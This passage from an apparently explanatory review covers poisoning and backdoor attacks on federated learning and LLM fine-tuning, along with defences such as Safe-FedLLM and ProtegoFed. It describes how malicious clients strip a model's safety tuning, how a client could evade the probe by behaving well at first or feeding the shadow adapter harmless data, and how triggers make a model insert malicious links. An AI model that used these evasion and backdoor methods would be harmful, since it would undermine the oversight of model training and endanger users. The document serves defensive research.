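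Robust aggregation can reduce accuracy even when every client is honest. On CIFAR-10 with a fairly mild Dirichlet split (α = 1), plain averaging and norm clipping both reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2%, the geometric median 84.6%, the coordinate-wise median 84.2%, Bulyan 81.1% and Krum only 46.9%. Apart from Krum's, these losses are much smaller than those in the most skewed small simulations.

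Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks on general accuracy, so their reassuring results do not apply to backdoor attacks. They note that simple label-flipping can plant a backdoor despite the best existing defences, and cite an earlier attack that achieved over 90% accuracy on its backdoor task in a next-word prediction model.

Later attack papers have only partly adopted the lower attacker shares. *Poisoning with A Pill* (2024) tested 10% malicious clients, a thousand times the ceiling for model poisoning. Its method for strengthening existing attacks had less effect in the cross-device than in the cross-silo setting because the server did not sample attackers in every round, which agrees with the argument that sampling dilutes an attack. *XFED* (2026) simulated 10,000 clients and sampled 1% of them per round, but its lowest attacker share was 1%, a hundred times the ceiling. *BadSampler*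 (2024) states that its experiments stay within all the production ranges, which makes its claim to poison Byzantine-robust systems a more direct challenge.

### What is known about deployments

Besides Google's keyboard, Shejwalkar and colleagues list speech recognition in Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank as deployed uses of federated learning. They reported in 2021 that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule in practical use, because it is efficient. Operators may have changed their systems since.

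Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely among banks and hospitals, because these participants have signed contracts and maintain their software professionally. They simulated data poisoning with 50 organisations, where the bad data came from either a small share of each organisation's customers or most of the customers of a few organisations. The bad data did no damage, even with plain averaging. However, the argument about contracts rests on their judgement alone, and a single dishonest or hacked organisation would make up a far larger share of the clients than a single phone does in a system of phones.

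A more recent example is Fubon Financial Holdings in Taiwan, which uses federated learning to detect fraud. *Bilateral AI Partnerships Alone Won't Secure Australia. Here's a Multilateral Alternative* (2026), a RAND commentary, reports that the model detected fraud with an 80% success rate and kept NT$360 million from criminals. These figures are second-hand and lack a baseline, and they measure the model's usefulness rather than its resistance to poisoning. The commentary names no defence against malicious participants.

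RAND recommends that Australia and its neighbours train shared models on cyber incidents, disinformation and shipping. Such a project would combine the conditions that are hardest for robust aggregation. If five countries took part, one compromised member would make up 20% of the clients, and each country's data would probably differ from the others'. The attacker might also be a state, which could easily afford a few phones.

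Neither Shejwalkar and colleagues nor RAND describes a poisoning attack on a deployed federated system, but this is only weak evidence that none has happened. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy cannot know that it would have reached 85% without an attack. Backdoors are even harder to notice, and secure aggregation would hinder any investigation. An operator that found an attack might also prefer not to publish it.

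### How adapters change what the server combines

Organisations can also use federated learning to fine-tune a large language model that someone else has already trained. Sending all its weights every round would be expensive, so clients usually train small adapters instead. The most common method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

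If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they contain only 65,536 weights. Clients send A and B, and the server normally averages each separately.

Robust aggregation takes much less computation when clients train only adapter weights. In an experiment in *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), each client trained 3.41 million adapter weights for a model with about 8 billion weights. At 32 bits per weight, each client's update is 14 MB instead of 32 GB, so even comparing every pair of updates takes little time.

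But the server now combines two factors of the change rather than the change itself. If one client has B = 1 and A = 1 and another has B = 3 and A = 3, their corrections are 1 and 9, which average to 5. Averaging the factors separately gives 2 × 2 = 4. Two clients can also make the same correction with different factors, since doubling B and halving A leaves BA unchanged. A rule such as Krum would then measure a distance between the clients even though their corrections have the same effect on the model. These discrepancies should stay limited while clients start each round from the same A and B. Still, a guarantee based on κ would bound the error in A and B, but not directly the error in BA.

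### Clients that teach a model to be harmful

Instruction tuning, which trains a language model on pairs of instructions and suitable responses, is one way developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, showed that malicious clients can undo this by running the normal training procedure on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The clients can take such pairs from public safety datasets or have another language model write them.

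The attack reduced the model's safety rate by up to 70%, and the best of six existing defences recovered only four percentage points. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between honest and malicious updates. Both train the model to answer directly and in detail, with honest clients using ordinary questions and attackers using dangerous ones.

Tao and colleagues tested more of the rules discussed earlier. They used ten clients with 500 examples each, and the server sampled three clients in each of 100 rounds. The honest clients trained on ordinary chatbot conversations. The table gives results for one of the four dataset combinations, with three malicious clients. The first score for each model is the percentage of responses to harmful requests that passed a pattern-matching check, and the second is the percentage that a language model rated safe.

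| Method | Llama3.1-8B: patterns | Llama3.1-8B: judge | Qwen2.5-7B: patterns | Qwen2.5-7B: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean, no attackers | 90.8 | 75.8 | 97.7 | 96.2 |
| Plain mean | 51.7 | 14.8 | 60.8 | 44.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 51.5 | 11.4 | 60.4 | 43.5 |
| FoolsGold | 53.3 | 18.1 | 72.1 | 61.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2 | 20.6 | 72.9 | 59.0 |
| Safe-FedLLM, step level | 88.9 | 76.4 | 70.4 | 58.5 |
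| Safe-FedLLM, client level | 84.4 | 66.0 | 69.0 | 56.7 |
| Safe-FedLLM, shadow level | 91.9 | 77.1 | 97.9 | 96.9 |

FoolsGold and Multi-Krum helped somewhat on Qwen but left both models far less safe than they were without attackers. With a different set of honest conversations, Llama did slightly worse on the judge's score under Multi-Krum (4.4%) than under plain averaging (7.9%). Llama's score on a general helpfulness test rose from 2.72 without attackers to 3.18 with them, so an operator who checked only helpfulness would have missed the attack.

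However, the experiment's conditions were very unfavourable to the older rules. With three updates per round, Krum's guarantee does not cover even one attacker. When three of ten clients are malicious and the server samples three, attackers form a majority in 18% of rounds. The scores show that these rules fail in very small rounds, but not how they would perform with 25 or 50 clients per round.

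### A classifier for malicious adapters

Safe-FedLLM, the defence by Tao and colleagues, uses a trained classifier, or probe, to identify malicious updates instead of looking for outliers. Before training begins, the server fits the probe, a logistic regression, to labelled examples of honest and malicious updates, using the changes in B in the model's first layer. During training, the probe estimates how likely each client's update is to be malicious, and the server weights the client accordingly. The server skips the round if the average weight falls below 0.2.

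The three versions differ in which updates the probe examines:

- The step-level version checks every local training step and keeps a running tally for each client, in which older evidence counts for less.
- The client-level version checks only the last step of a round and averages the results over the rounds in which that client took part.
- The shadow-level version has each client train a second adapter that serves only for inspection. If the probe flags a fraction ρ of its steps, the client's weight is (1 − ρ)⁷, so a client with half its steps flagged keeps less than 1% of its weight.

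The first two versions are a form of client history. The probe became less accurate as the model changed during training, so Tao and colleagues fix each client's weight after 20 rounds. This leaves both versions vulnerable to a client that behaves well for 20 rounds and then attacks, because it would keep its good weight until the end of training.

The shadow adapter avoids this drift because it always starts from the same point. On Llama, it let the server identify at least 99% of malicious updates while flagging fewer than 1% of honest ones. It added about 3% to training time but doubled GPU memory use, from 20.6 GB to 41.2 GB. It also depends on the client's cooperation, because a client that controls its own software could train the shadow adapter on harmless data and the real one on harmful data.

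Tao and colleagues found that a simple classifier could separate malicious updates from honest ones, while Ye and colleagues had found them indistinguishable. These findings can both be right, because rules such as Krum compare unlabelled updates with one another, whereas the classifier was trained on labelled ones. The training and test updates came from different samples of the same four datasets, and from the same base model with the same random starting adapter. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may not be able to guarantee the same starting point and that a classifier trained for one model may not work on another.

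The probe may have learned to recognise the datasets rather than the harm, so it could misclassify honest clients with unusual data. All the honest updates came from two collections of chatbot conversations. A hospital that fine-tunes on clinical notes would produce updates unlike either the honest or the malicious examples, and we can't tell from these tests how the probe would classify them.

Ye and colleagues repair the combined model instead of judging clients. After aggregation, the server fine-tunes it for a few steps on ordinary requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with safe ones. A language model, even the one being repaired, can write both sets. The fine-tuning raised safety by up to 69 percentage points, sometimes above the level of a model trained without attackers. The server needs neither individual updates nor an estimate of f, and it has no reason to exclude unusual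 clients. The repair covers only the kinds of harm included in the fine-tuning data, so it may leave a backdoor with an unknown trigger in place.

*FedEAT* (Pang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines the geometric median with training against adversarial inputs. Its threat model is an attacker who manipulates the prompts a model receives, rather than a malicious client.

### Backdoors without a malicious client

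An attacker may not need to control any client, because companies that fine-tune language models collect data from users, and a malicious user can slip poisoned examples into that data. In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when such examples reach every client. They split question-answering datasets evenly among 25 honest clients and poisoned 10% of each client's examples, so that a trigger in the question made the model add a malicious link to its answer.

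The attack was tested with four kinds of trigger on four datasets. With plain averaging, it succeeded more than 90% of the time in 13 of the 16 cases. The count was also 13 with the trimmed mean, and it was 12 with either Krum or the coordinate-wise median. Accuracy on ordinary questions mostly stayed about the same.

No aggregation rule could be expected to prevent this attack. Every client followed the protocol, so f was zero, and every update pushed the model towards the backdoor. A rule with a small κ guarantees a result close to the average of the honest updates. That guarantee held, but the attack succeeded because the average was poisoned.

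ProtegoFed, the method proposed in the paper, therefore examines training examples rather than updates. It runs once, before training:

1. Each client computes a gradient for every example, converts it into frequencies and groups similar examples together. It sends the server the centre of its largest group.
2. The server groups these centres, finds the largest group and sends its centre back to the clients.
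3. Each client groups its examples again with this shared centre included, and keeps only the examples that fall into the same group as the centre.

The shared centre helps clients whose data are mostly poisoned, since their largest group is the wrong one. In the 16 main tests, the method found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples, and none of the attacks succeeded. It reduced accuracy on clean data by less than one percentage point. It also stopped one of the attacks on nine models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. On the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, the reported detection scores imply that nearly half of the examples it removed were clean.

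Zhao and colleagues also tested uneven data, but they mainly varied the share of poisoned examples at each client. The clean examples in each test still came from a single question-answering dataset. The method keeps one group of examples per client, so a client whose clean data fall into two distinct groups, such as questions in two languages, could lose one of them. The method keeps all of a client's data when the groups are poorly separated, but this would not help a client whose groups are clearly distinct. Clients must also report their centres honestly. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding a separate defence against malicious clients, but that defence would again have to distinguish them from honest clients with unusual data.
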